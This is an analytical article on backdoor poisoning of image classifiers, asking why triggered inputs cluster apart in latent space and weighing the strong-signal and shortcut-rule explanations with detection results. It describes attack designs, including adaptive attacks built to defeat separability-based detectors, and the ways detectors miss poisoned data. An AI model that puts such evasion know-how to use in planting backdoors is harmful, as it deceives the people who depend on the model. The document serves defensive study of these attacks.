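# Why backdoored models represent triggered inputs separately: strong trigger signal or separate shortcut rule

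## Backdoor poisoning and the separate cluster of poisoned inputs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker tampers only with a small part of the training data, and the victim chooses the network and trains it from scratch. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and researchers who looked inside backdoored classifiers repeatedly found that the network represents the tampered images separately from genuine images with the same label. The two current explanations are that the network learns an excessively strong signal for the trigger, and that it learns a separate rule which ignores the rest of the image.

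An attacker can backdoor a classifier of animal and vehicle photographs by pasting a small white patch into a corner of some dog images and labelling them "bird" before training. Dog is the source class, bird is the target class, and the patched, mislabelled dog images are the poisoned inputs. The trained model still classifies ordinary dog images correctly, but it classifies new dog images with the patch as birds. A triggered input is any image with the patch, in training or afterwards and whatever its label. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Many attacks poison images from all classes, so the patch also makes the model classify a lorry as a bird. A source-specific backdoor works only on images from certain classes, such as dogs.

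An attacker needs to poison very few images. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and poisoned 150 of them, or 0.3%. Their backdoored models classified between 91.5% and 92.1% of clean test images correctly, against 92.0% for a model trained without poison, so checking accuracy would not reveal the attack. The attacks succeeded on around 90% or more of new images with the trigger, which shows that the networks had learned the trigger and not just memorised the 150 poisoned images. Other experiments poison far more of the data; *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses rates between 5% and 50%.

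### From the latent representation to the class scores

It helps to cut the network in two just before its last layer. The first part, the feature extractor, turns an image into a vector h, the latent representation. In ResNet-20, the network behind the main results of Qi and colleagues, h has 64 entries. The second part is linear: it has one weight vector w and one constant c for each class, and from these it computes a class score, or logit:

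z(bird) = w(bird) · h + c(bird)

The network predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin of a training example is the logit of its label minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is positive exactly when the network predicts the label.

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the label. That probability is exp(z) for the label divided by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. If only two classes matter, the loss depends only on the margin m and equals log(1 + exp(−m)). Suppose that early in training a patched dog has a logit of 6 for "dog" and 1 for "bird". Its label is "bird", so its margin is −5 and its loss is about 5.01. If training raises the margin to +5, the loss drops to about 0.007. Raising the margin further always lowers the loss a little more, though the loss never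 reaches zero.

Only the poisoned dog images contain the patch, so a network that raises the bird logit when the patch appears reduces the loss on those images with almost no increase in loss on other inputs. Raising the bird logit for all dogs would cause a high loss on thousands of correctly labelled dog images.

The loss does not determine where the patched dogs end up among the latent representations. The ten logits depend on h through ten weight vectors, and adding the same amount to all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so at most nine directions in the 64-dimensional space affect the output. Two images can agree in those nine directions and lie far apart in the other 55. The patched dogs could therefore have the same loss whether they lie among the birds or in a region of their own, and finding out which happens requires measuring their representations.

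### Latent separation and the silhouette score

Latent separation is the observation that poisoned inputs and genuine members of the target class form different clusters of latent representations. A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target class takes each label in turn, computes the latent representations of all training examples with that label, and looks for clusters. The images labelled "dog" should form a single cluster, while those labelled "bird" should form two, the real birds and the patched dogs. The definition only compares examples with the same label, so it doesn't specify how close the patched dogs lie to ordinary dogs.

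The usual measure is the silhouette score. For a given point, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its mean distance to the members of the other cluster. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A patched dog at a mean distance of 2 from the other poisoned inputs and 4 from the real birds has a score of (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5. If the two distances were swapped, the score would be −0.5, and if they were equal, it would be 0. The score of a data set is the average over its points and lies between −1 and 1. (Qi and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1 in their main text, but their own formula allows negative values.) The experimenter knows which images are poisoned and supplies the two clusters, so the score measures the gap between two known groups. A defender without that knowledge may or may not be able to find them.

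Qi and colleagues measured six standard attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, each with 150 poisoned inputs, and averaged over three training runs:

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | small fixed patch | 99.9% | 0.474 |
| Dynamic | pattern that a second network generates anew for each image | 97.5% | 0.436 |
| CL ("clean label") | patch on correctly labelled images with slightly altered pixels | 93.6% | 0.396 |
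| ISSBA | invisible pattern, different for each image | 95.3% | 0.393 |
| TaCT | opaque square, effective only on one source class | 96.5% | 0.287 |
| Blend | faint cartoon picture laid over the whole image at 20% opacity | 89.0% | 0.261 |

All six scores are positive, but none is close to 1. A point with BadNet's score is about half as far from its own group as from the other, while a point with Blend's score is about three quarters as far. The CL attack differs in that its poisoned inputs really do belong to the target class. The attacker alters their pixels with an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to mislead a classifier, and then adds the trigger. These images separate as clearly as those of ISSBA, so poisoned inputs can form a separate cluster even when their labels are correct.

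More successful attacks tend to separate poisoned inputs more. BadNet comes first and Blend last in both columns, and the rank correlation between the columns is 0.77. With six attacks, that could well be chance, and TaCT is an exception, with a higher success rate than CL or ISSBA but a much lower separation score. Unlike the other attacks, TaCT also trains on another 150 images that carry the trigger but keep their true labels, so the network learns to ignore the square outside the source class.

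Small differences between the scores deserve little weight. About 5,000 genuine images and only 150 poisoned ones carry the target label, so a plain average over all of them consists almost entirely of the scores of genuine images. It mainly reflects how far the genuine images lie from the poisoned ones relative to the spread of the genuine images, and hardly depends on how tightly the poisoned inputs are packed.

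### Limits of the observation

Most pictures of latent separation come from t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Seeing separate islands in such a plot does not establish that the clusters are well separated in the original data, although well-separated clusters do appear as islands. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data whose own score is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof uses the fact that adding a constant to every squared distance between points leaves the plot unchanged. For example, two groups with distance 1 within each group and distance 2 between them have a silhouette score of 0.5. Adding 100 to all squared distances changes 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, which lowers the score to about 0.015, but t-SNE still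 draws the same two islands.

The scores in the table above do not have this weakness, because Qi and colleagues computed them from the latent representations themselves. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) has a larger and more recent set of measurements, covering ten attacks on four data sets, but its silhouette scores do have the weakness because they were computed on two-dimensional t-SNE plots. For CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 network, it reports 0.355 for BadNet and 0.276 for Blend at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and 0.507 and 0.473 at 5%. BadNet scores higher than Blend, as Qi and colleagues also found, but the values from the two papers are not comparable. The higher scores at 5% don't necessarily mean a wider gap, because a higher rate also gives the poisoned inputs more weight in the average. Tajalli and colleagues also ranked the attacks on CIFAR-10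 by a related index of overlap, and the rankings from t-SNE and from the raw representations had a correlation of only 0.52.

Their result on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, is the hardest to reconcile with any general claim. The Blend attack at 5% reached a success rate of 98.9% with a silhouette score of only 0.022, so a backdoor can evidently work almost perfectly with almost no separation by this measure. The low score may be partly due to the measure treating all poisoned inputs as one cluster. If they split into groups by source class, as Tajalli and colleagues observed for an attack that warps the image slightly, the score falls even when every group is separate from the target class.

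The ranking of attacks is also uncertain. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports nearly the opposite of the table, with BadNet's inputs merging well with the target class and Blend's forming a distinct cluster. The results may disagree because that study tracked mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) during training and did not measure distances.

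The separation also depends on the layer, so a search in the last layer alone can miss a difference that exists earlier in the network. *FLARE* (2024) examined shallow, middle and deep layers on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned. For a version of BadNet that sends each class to a different wrong class, the separation was visible in the shallow and middle layers and faded in the deeper ones. For the corresponding version of the warping attack, it was hardly visible in most layers. These attacks have no single target class, so they lie somewhat outside the definition above, and the evidence is again t-SNE plots.

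Poisoned inputs can form a separate cluster even when a detector fails to find it. Activation Clustering, an early detector, splits the examples under each label into two groups and discards a group if it holds less than 35% of them. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, it removed every BadNet input but no Blend or ISSBA inputs. SPECTRE, a later detector built on robust statistics, removed 96% of the Blend inputs and all of the ISSBA inputs from the same kind of data. Activation Clustering also discarded no genuine images in the Blend and ISSBA cases, so it probably divided the genuine images between two groups that were both too large to discard. Its removal rates for Dynamic, CL and TaCT were all between 30% and 34%, as expected if it succeeded in one training run out of three. With 300 poisoned inputs instead of 150, its removal rate for Blend rose from 0% to 85%.

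SPECTRE also misses some poisoned inputs. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, it removed none of the Blend inputs, while Activation Clustering removed 85%. SPECTRE removes inputs only from the class it ranks as most suspicious, so ranking the wrong class first would explain this result.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that nobody can detect poisoned inputs without assuming something about the data or the attack. It lists latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean inputs form separate clusters in the model's latent space, as the basis of one family of defences. An attacker who knows of such a defence can try to violate its assumption. Qi and colleagues built two attacks to do this, and both considerably reduced the separation.

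Detectors still look for a separate cluster of poisoned inputs. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) splits the examples under each label into two clusters, much as Activation Clustering did. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same idea, as its title suggests. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two of the oldest methods. Its clustering step flagged between 466 and 471 of 471 poisoned chest X-rays in five runs, with no false alarms, but flagged nothing on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. Half of the CIFAR-10 images with the target label were poisoned, and a safeguard prevents the method from flagging groups of that size. The study did not check whether the poisoned and clean images had still formed separate clusters.

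*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also starts from latent separability, which it calls a fundamental difference between backdoored and benign models, but it does not look for clusters or measure distances. Its detector examines a trained model without using any data. It constructs typical latent representations for each class, mixes them in pairs, and records the smallest share of the second representation that changes the model's answer to the second class. Unusually high or low shares mark a model as suspect. Across six attacks that work on images from any class, including the two from Qi and colleagues, the detector caught at least 91% of the backdoored models on each of four data sets and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the benign ones. The shares measure how easily one representation overrides another in the model's output, which can stay abnormal even when an attacker has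 brought the clusters close together.

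## The two explanations and what each predicts

Qi and colleagues give both explanations of latent separation in a single paragraph of their paper, as intuitions behind the design of their two attacks. They neither prove nor separately test either one. Writing each explanation out as premises and a conclusion shows where its argument is weak and how much the two conflict.

### A signal that overrides the rest of the image

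The strong-signal explanation runs as follows:

1. A patched dog still has the semantic features of a dog, and these raise its logit for "dog".
2. To fit the label "bird", the network has to push the patched dog out of its source class and into the target class.
3. The network therefore learns a trigger signal strong enough to override all semantic features.
4. Among the images labelled "bird", only the poisoned inputs carry this signal.
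5. The poisoned inputs therefore form a cluster of their own.

The strong-signal explanation goes back to *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018), which argued that training boosts the trigger's signal because the trigger alone strongly indicates the label. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) partly attributes the tight, distant clusters of poisoned inputs in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to the same cause.

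The third premise is the weakest. In the earlier example, a patched dog had logits of 6 for "dog" and 1 for "bird", so the trigger has to add just over 5 to the margin (the bird logit minus the dog logit) for the model to answer "bird". Qi and colleagues call the learned signal excessively strong, which would mean it adds far more than that. Reducing the loss explains little of this excess, because raising the margin from +5 to +15 lowers the loss by less than 0.007. A better explanation is that one trigger has to work on every poisoned image. If a typical dog image has a margin of −5 and the clearest one has a margin of −12, a trigger that adds 13 is enough for both, but it adds about 8 more than the typical image needs.

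The trigger displacement, δ(x) = h(x with trigger) − h(x), makes the claim exact. Because the last layer is linear, the trigger changes the difference between the bird and dog logits by

(w(bird) − w(dog)) · δ(x)

Dominance is how far this number exceeds the lead "dog" had without the trigger. The third premise is about this number, but the conclusion is about distances between vectors. A large contribution to the logits can come from a long displacement or from large weights in the last layer, but only a long displacement moves the clusters far apart.

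### A rule that uses only the trigger

The separate-rule explanation has these steps:

1. The trigger alone is enough to predict the label "bird", whichever animal the image shows.
2. Learning the trigger is independent of the semantic features that the main task uses, or only weakly related to them.
3. The network therefore fits the poisoned inputs by a rule that uses only the trigger, and in effect learns two unrelated tasks.
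4. Nothing in training favours similar representations for the inputs of two unrelated tasks.
5. The poisoned inputs and the real birds therefore form separate clusters.

The conclusion does not follow from the fourth step, because a lack of reasons for similarity doesn't imply a difference. The fourth step is also not quite true, since patched dogs and real birds pass through the same last layer and must both produce a high bird logit. Their representations are therefore alike in some of the directions that affect the output. They could differ in the other directions, but the argument doesn't show that they do.

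Some attacks violate the second step by design. *BaDExpert* (2023), which proposes a detector, lists several whose backdoor depends on the main task. In an all-to-all attack, for example, the model must output the class before the true one, so it has to recognise the true class. The list also includes TaCT, whose trigger works on only one source class. TaCT's poisoned inputs still separate about as clearly as Blend's, so latent separation does not require a rule that uses the trigger alone.

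TaCT is also hard to explain with a signal that overrides all semantic features, because such a signal would turn lorries into birds as well. A weaker signal could explain it. Suppose a dog image has logits of 6 for "dog", 1 for "bird" and 0 for "lorry", and a lorry image has 6 for "lorry" and 0 for the others. If the trigger subtracts 8 from the dog logit and adds 3 to the bird logit, the dog image is classified as "bird" (bird 4, lorry 0, dog −2), while the lorry image is still classified as "lorry" (lorry 6, bird 3, dog −8).

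One experiment supports the idea that a network can learn the trigger rule while learning little of the main task. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a small two-layer branch to an ordinary image classifier. The branch ran from the image straight to the last layer, and the prediction was the average of the two branches' outputs. During the first epochs (passes through the training data), the small branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main branch under all five attacks. After one epoch, most of BadNet's poisoned inputs formed a tight cluster in the small branch but were scattered in the main branch, often near their true classes.

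An ordinary network has no such branch, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary network keeps the two tasks apart. Zhu and colleagues even describe BadNet's poisoned inputs as highly entangled with clean ones in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. They base this on a t-SNE plot, and it is hard to reconcile with the separation that Qi and colleagues measured in ResNet-20.

### How far the explanations compete

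Qi and colleagues call the two explanations "heuristic and mutually complementary". The trigger-signal explanation concerns how much the trigger adds to the class scores, and the shortcut-rule explanation concerns which parts of the image the decision depends on. A network can have both a strong trigger signal and a rule that ignores content.

The two explanations are also easy to confuse. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a model that maps triggered inputs to the target label regardless of their content, because the trigger shifts the latent representation in a certain direction. But if the shift is the same for every input, the representation still contains the content, and the model ignores it only in the sense that the shift is large enough to override it.

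To counter both supposed causes, Qi and colleagues put the trigger on additional training images and kept their true labels. A network with an overriding trigger signal would misclassify these images, and so would a rule based on the trigger alone. Half of the triggered training images kept their true labels in the Adaptive-Blend attack, and two thirds did in Adaptive-Patch.

This limits the signal. Suppose the network cannot distinguish the correctly labelled patched dogs from the mislabelled ones. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the predicted probability of "bird" equals the share of these dogs labelled "bird". The margin is then 0 if the share is one half and −0.69 if it is one third. For a dog that starts at −5, the trigger should contribute 5 or 4.3, not the 10 needed for a comfortable margin of +5. The calculation holds whether the network adds a signal to the content or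 replaces the content.

The silhouette scores fell to 0.107 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.086 for Adaptive-Patch. Both explanations predict a decrease, so the result does not favour either. Both attacks also used fainter and more varied triggers during training, which could have reduced the separation.

The two explanations disagree about what causes the cluster. If the cause is a strong trigger signal, weakening the signal should remove the cluster, even if the rule still ignores content. If the cause is a separate shortcut rule, making the network combine trigger and content should remove the cluster, even if the signal stays strong.

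### Whether a backdoor is a shortcut

Qi and colleagues took the term "shortcut rule" from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which classifies decision rules by the data on which they work. A shortcut works on the training data and on new data from the same distribution, but fails on data that differ systematically, where the intended solution still works. In the paper's example, a network is trained to distinguish stars from moons in images where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the locations, so it does well on new images with the same arrangement but does no better than random guessing when location no longer indicates shape.

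The rule "a patch means bird" fits the definition. It gives the expected label for the poisoned training images and for new images poisoned in the same way, but it fails on a patched image of a dog that the user wants to classify as a dog. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more formal definition, in which a model takes a shortcut if it relies on features irrelevant to the intended task instead of the relevant ones. The paper lists data poisoning as a deliberate source of shortcuts.

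A backdoor is still an unusual shortcut. Normally the unintended and intended features agree during training. Most photographs of cows show both a cow and grass, for example, so a network could use either. Geirhos and colleagues explain the preference for grass by a principle of least effort. In an image of a dog with a trigger patch and the label "bird", the features conflict, because the animal's shape indicates "dog". The harder, intended rule can't fit these images, so the network has to use the trigger or memorise them. The CL attack is closer to the normal case because its labels are correct.

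The backdoored network also keeps the intended rule. A patch doesn't help classify the 49,850 training images without one, so the network has to learn something like "bird if there is a patch, otherwise whatever the animal is". Because so few images have a patch, the correlation between patch and label over the whole data set is weak. If none of the 150 poisoned images shows a bird, the correlation coefficient is only about 0.16, even though every patched image is labeled "bird".

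The definition classifies rules by their answers, not by how the network represents its inputs. It also allows a shortcut to use other features, although Geirhos and colleagues mention models whose decisions depend on a single pixel. So calling a backdoor a shortcut does not establish that the rule uses only the trigger, or that poisoned inputs should form a separate cluster.

Some researchers use "shortcut" to mean a route through the network. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) use it for an unusually direct path from input to output, and they look for such paths in groups of neurons that are active together. They trained 70 ResNet-18 models on ordinary CIFAR-10 and 70 on each of six versions with noise designed to prevent useful learning, and found clear differences in these groups between the models trained on ordinary data and those trained on noisy data. The small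 branch in Zhu and colleagues' experiment is also a shortcut in this sense. A direct path could carry either a strong signal or a separate rule, so finding one does not show which explanation is right.

### A toy model with two coordinates

A latent representation with only two coordinates is enough to show why the cluster alone cannot decide between the explanations. Let u stand for content and v for the trigger. Three birds have u = 2, 3 and 4, three dogs have u = −2, −3 and −4, and all six have v = 0. The difference between the bird and dog logits is

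D = u + kv

where k is the weight of the trigger coordinate in the last layer. The network answers "bird" if D is positive. The table shows three ways in which it could classify patched dogs as birds, with silhouette scores for the three birds and three patched dogs.

| Case | Patched dogs (u, v) | k | D | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content kept, large trigger value added | (−2, 12), (−3, 12), (−4, 12) | 1 | 10, 9, 8 | 0.90 |
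| All triggered inputs on one point | (0, 5) for all three | 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 0.89 |
| Content kept, small shift | (−2, 2), (−3, 2), (−4, 2) | 5 | 8, 7, 6 | 0.79 |

In their pure forms, the strong-signal explanation has the model add a large trigger value, and the separate-rule explanation has it map all triggered inputs to one point. The separate rule doesn't need a strong signal because it sets the content coordinate to zero. With no content value to offset the trigger, any positive v would be enough.

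With the small shift, the patched dogs move by only 2, while the average dog and the average bird are 6 apart, so the patched dogs stay close to the ordinary dogs. The trigger still adds 10 to D because its weight is 5. This weight has no effect on clean images, where v is always zero. The trigger signal can therefore be strong in the class scores even though it is weak in the latent representation.

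The patched dogs form a separate cluster in all three cases. Even when the network answers "bird", they would merge with the real birds only if the patch had the same effect as a real bird's features, moving them to about u = 3 and v = 0.

Theory gives some support to the small shift. In a simplified setting where the class and trigger directions are perpendicular, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows that a model is most sensitive to triggers along the directions in which the data vary least. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that these are the best directions for an attacker, and that an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed if the clean data do not vary along its direction. Both results concern directions in the input data, so they apply to latent representations only by analogy.

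*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) argues that backdoor training pulls the target class's boundary towards the clean data in latent space. It identifies the target class as the one that an unusually small shift can reach. The boundary also moves closer in the toy model, where the average dog is 3 away from it when k = 0 and 0.59 away when k = 5. A small shift is enough to cross a nearby boundary, but the real trigger may still move the input much further.

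*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* estimated how much information the last hidden layer keeps about the input image, and found results that resemble the other two cases. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the layer kept more information about BadNet's poisoned images than about clean ones, and the cluster of poisoned images split into smaller ones during training. This resembles the case where the content is kept and the trigger value is large. For Blend, the information about poisoned images fell almost to zero, as it would if they all landed on one point.

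The same network can therefore handle two triggers in different ways. The result also depends on the poisoning rate, since under the warping attack the network kept a moderate amount of information at 10% but almost none at 1%. But the estimates include any difference between images, so BadNet's high value does not prove that the network kept the source class in particular.

### Predictions that could tell them apart

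Qi and colleagues do not derive separate tests for the two explanations. The predictions below come from the toy model and are not published results. They compare a strong trigger signal that leaves the input's content in the representation with a separate rule that maps all triggered inputs to one point.

| Question | Strong signal | Separate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can one read the source class from the representation of a triggered input? | Yes, because the trigger adds to the content | No, at least not in the directions that affect the class scores |
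| Does the true class return gradually as the trigger fades? | Yes, and the images with the clearest content switch back first | No, all images switch back at about the same point |
| Can the network learn the backdoor if it cannot learn the main task? | Yes, but with a weaker signal, because there is little to override | Yes, as well as before |
| Does weakening the signal remove the cluster? | Yes | No, as long as the rule still works |

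Both explanations also predict that the trigger alone is enough to make the model answer "bird". An image with no recognisable content has u = 0, and D is 12 if the trigger adds a large value and 5 if all triggered inputs land on one point. Even with the small shift, D is 10. Tests with trigger-only images therefore cannot distinguish between the explanations, and neither can a high attack success rate across all source classes.

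Whether one can read the source class is the most useful of the four questions, but the answer depends on which directions one examines. A network could store the source class in the 55 directions that don't affect the output and still decide by the trigger alone, so it is more informative to check whether the class scores of triggered images still depend on content. In the toy model, D varies from 8 to 10 with a strong signal and is always 5 with a separate rule.

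Fading the trigger helps distinguish the two explanations only if the separate rule turns on abruptly. All images would then switch back suddenly at the same trigger strength, which would favour the separate rule. With a strong signal, the three dogs switch back to "dog" when the trigger value falls below 33%, 25% and 17% of its full size, the clearest dog first. A gradual return fits both explanations, because a separate rule could also move each input gradually from its original position to the common point, in which case the dogs switch back at 44%, 38% and 29% of the way.

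If the main task is impossible to learn, for example because the clean images have random labels, the network can still learn the backdoor under both explanations, but they differ in how strong the signal should be. The trigger has no image content to override, so any positive trigger value gives the right answer. The strong-signal explanation therefore predicts a weaker signal than in normal training. Measuring only the attack success rate would not reveal this difference.

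The strong-signal explanation, as Qi and colleagues state it, implies the prediction about weakening the signal, but the toy model does not fully support that prediction. When the trigger value is reduced from 12 to 5, the network still classifies all three patched dogs as birds, and the silhouette score falls only from 0.90 to 0.83. Most of the remaining gap exists because the patched dogs still have the features of dogs. A cluster that survives a weaker signal would therefore be evidence that excessive strength did not cause it, but would not show that the network had learned a separate rule.

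## How far the trigger moves a hidden representation

According to the strong-signal explanation, the trigger contributes far more to the class scores than is needed to change the label. The network's last layer is linear, so the amount needed is simple to calculate, and anyone with the model and the trigger can measure the actual amount.

### The condition for a label flip

Take a clear photograph of a dog with a logit of 9 for "dog" and 1 for "bird". Its clean margin, meaning the lead of the source class over the target class without the trigger, is 8. With the trigger displacement δ, the lead of "bird" over "dog" changes from −8 to

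−8 + (w(bird) − w(dog)) · δ

"Bird" scores higher than "dog" when the shift (w(bird) − w(dog)) · δ exceeds the clean margin of 8. In general, the target class scores higher than the source class when the dot product of the displacement δ and the difference between the target-class and source-class weights exceeds the clean margin.

The shift is the length of the weight difference times the distance the representation moves along it. If the weight difference has length 2, the representation has to move more than 4 in that direction to produce a shift of more than 8. A displacement at 60 degrees to the weight difference has to be twice as long to produce the same shift, and one at right angles produces no shift.

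With more than two classes, the same condition must hold between the target class and every other class. Suppose the dog photograph also has a logit of 4 for "lorry". A trigger that subtracts 9 from the dog logit and adds 1 to the bird logit shifts the difference between them by 10, which is enough to put "bird" above "dog". But the network then predicts "lorry", because the bird logit is only 2.

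### Overshoot, and why the loss rewards it

Overshoot is the achieved shift divided by the needed shift. If the patch produces a shift of 20 where 8 is needed, the overshoot is 2.5 and "bird" leads by 12, which is the trigger's dominance. Overshoot becomes unstable for ambiguous pictures. For a dog picture with a clean margin of 0.5, the same patch has an overshoot of 40, so a median over many images is more informative than a mean.

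A trigger's signal is excessively strong only if its overshoot is well above the value that would make the network as confident about a patched input as it is about real examples of the target class. That value can exceed 1, so an overshoot above 1 is not by itself a sign of excess. For example, suppose the network favors "bird" over "dog" by 8 on real birds, and "dog" over "bird" by 8 on real dogs. To be equally confident that a patched dog is a bird, it needs a shift of 16, which is an overshoot of 2.

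A larger shift always lowers the cross-entropy loss, but by less and less. The two-class loss falls with the margin m at a rate of 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.0067 at 5 and about 0.000045 at 10. In an idealised case where training changes only the shift, at a speed equal to this rate, the patched dog's margin starts at −8 and reaches 0 after about 9 units of time, 5 after about 161, and 10 after about 22,000. In principle, the shift could therefore overshoot without limit, but in a training run of normal length it grows little once the network is confident. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training recipes include, also limits the growth.

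The shift grows further because the images share one trigger. In the earlier example, a shift of 13 leaves the clearest dog with a margin of 1 and the typical dog with a margin of 8. Increasing the shift still lowers the clearest dog's loss at a rate of 0.27, but lowers the typical dog's at a rate of only about 0.0003. The clearest dog's loss therefore has about 800 times as much effect as the typical dog's in increasing the common shift, and the increase applies to both dogs.

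### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry claimed that training amplifies the trigger and supported this with measurements on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNets with small triggers, in some cases a single pixel, and collected the representations of all images with the target label from a layer near the end of the network. They then subtracted the mean and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. The top three singular values measure how widely the representations spread along the three directions in which they vary most.

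| Images with the target label | Top singular value | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1194 | 1116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1613 | 1207 | 1130 |
| Cats only | 1017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1884 | 1031 | 914 |

The poisoned images raise the top value by 35% for birds and 85% for cats, but the second value by only 8% and 16%. A small group far from the rest has this effect. If the poisoned images make up a share ε of the total and Δ is the vector between the two group means, the covariance of the mixture is

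(1 − ε) Σ(clean) + ε Σ(poisoned) + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds spread only along the direction from the clean mean to the poisoned mean. The detector scores each image by its squared distance from the overall mean along the direction of greatest spread, then removes the images with the highest scores.

The same method failed on raw pixels, even without the random flips and translations that move the trigger around during training. Tran, Li and Madry concluded that the network must amplify the signal. The difference between the results on pixels and on hidden representations supports a weaker claim, that the signal grows relative to the variation among the other images. A network that discards backgrounds and lighting reduces that variation, so the signal can become easier to detect even if it does not grow in absolute size.

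The published figures allow a rough estimate of the gap between the clean and poisoned means. Adding the poisoned images moved the overall mean by 6.2 for the birds and 7.3 for the cats. If 500 poisoned images joined 5,000 clean ones, as in the paper's plots, they made up one eleventh of the total, so the gap was 11 times the movement, or about 68 for the birds and 81 for the cats. (With 250 poisoned images, the gap would imply larger top singular values than those measured.) In the direction in which they vary most, the clean birds have a standard deviation of about 17 and the clean cats about 14, so the gaps are about 4 and 5.6 standard deviations.

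These gaps include the ordinary difference between a plane and a bird, so they don't measure how far the trigger alone moves a representation. Placing the same planes among the birds without the trigger pixel would be a useful control, but the table doesn't include it.

Other results in the paper suggest that the trigger contributes to the signature. Tran, Li and Madry ran 18 ResNet experiments with 250 poisoned images each. In the 12 where the attack success rate was above 95%, the detector missed at most one poisoned image. In the other six, where the rate was below 90%, it missed between 1 and 57. If the ordinary difference between classes produced the whole signature, a poorly learned trigger should not have made detection harder.

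The gap also remains large enough for detection when the target class is more varied. Tran, Li and Madry merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and labelled poisoned cars as pets. The detector removed every poisoned car in all eight runs.

### How large a gap guarantees detection

Lemma 3.1 of the same paper gives a condition under which the method must work. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of both groups in every direction, and let ε be below one half. The lemma requires

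‖μ(clean) − μ(poisoned)‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Some threshold along the top direction then separates the groups, with less than a fraction ε of the clean images beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images within it. For ε = 0.05, the squared distance between the means must be at least 120σ², which puts them at least about 11σ apart.

The proof first shows that a gap this large dominates the covariance, so the top direction must capture at least two thirds of the squared distance between the means. That leaves a squared distance of at least 4σ²/ε, so the means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along this direction, or about 8.9σ in the example. A threshold roughly halfway between them is then σ/√ε, or about 4.5σ, from each. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, limits the share of a group further than t from its mean to σ²/t², which equals ε when t = σ/√ε.

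The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution. If both groups were normally distributed and the method had found the right direction, a gap of about 4σ would be enough for the same guarantee. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the lemma requires about 8.1σ, while the estimates above are 4σ and 5.6σ. The detector still missed at most 7 of the 500 in any of the ResNet runs. Detection can therefore succeed even when the means are less than 11σ apart. If it fails, the lemma's condition did not hold, but the groups may still have been well separated.

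### Whether the displacement is the same for every image

A spectral signature compares different images, while a displacement compares one image with and without the trigger. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, measured the displacement for 100 images after the first convolution and after each of the four blocks that follow. At each of these five points they computed the average displacement, subtracted it from the representations of triggered images, and let the rest of the network finish the classification. The corrected representation is

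h(x) + δ(x) − (average of δ)

If every image had the same displacement, the last two terms would cancel, and the network would classify triggered images as accurately as clean ones. Any shortfall in accuracy means that the displacement varies enough to change predictions. The table gives the results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned.

| Attack | Trigger | Accuracy on clean images | Corrected after first convolution | Corrected at best point | Corrected after last block |
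|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed patch | 91.8% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 78.6% |
| Blended | faint picture over the whole image | 93.6% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 50.6% |
| FTrojan | change in the image's frequencies | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 38.9% |
| Bpp | coarser colour values | 91.0% | 0.7% | 85.7% | 66.6% |
| WaNet | slight warping | 91.2% | 13.3% | 89.7% | 60.0% |
| Input-Aware | different pattern for each image | 91.3% | 2.7% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
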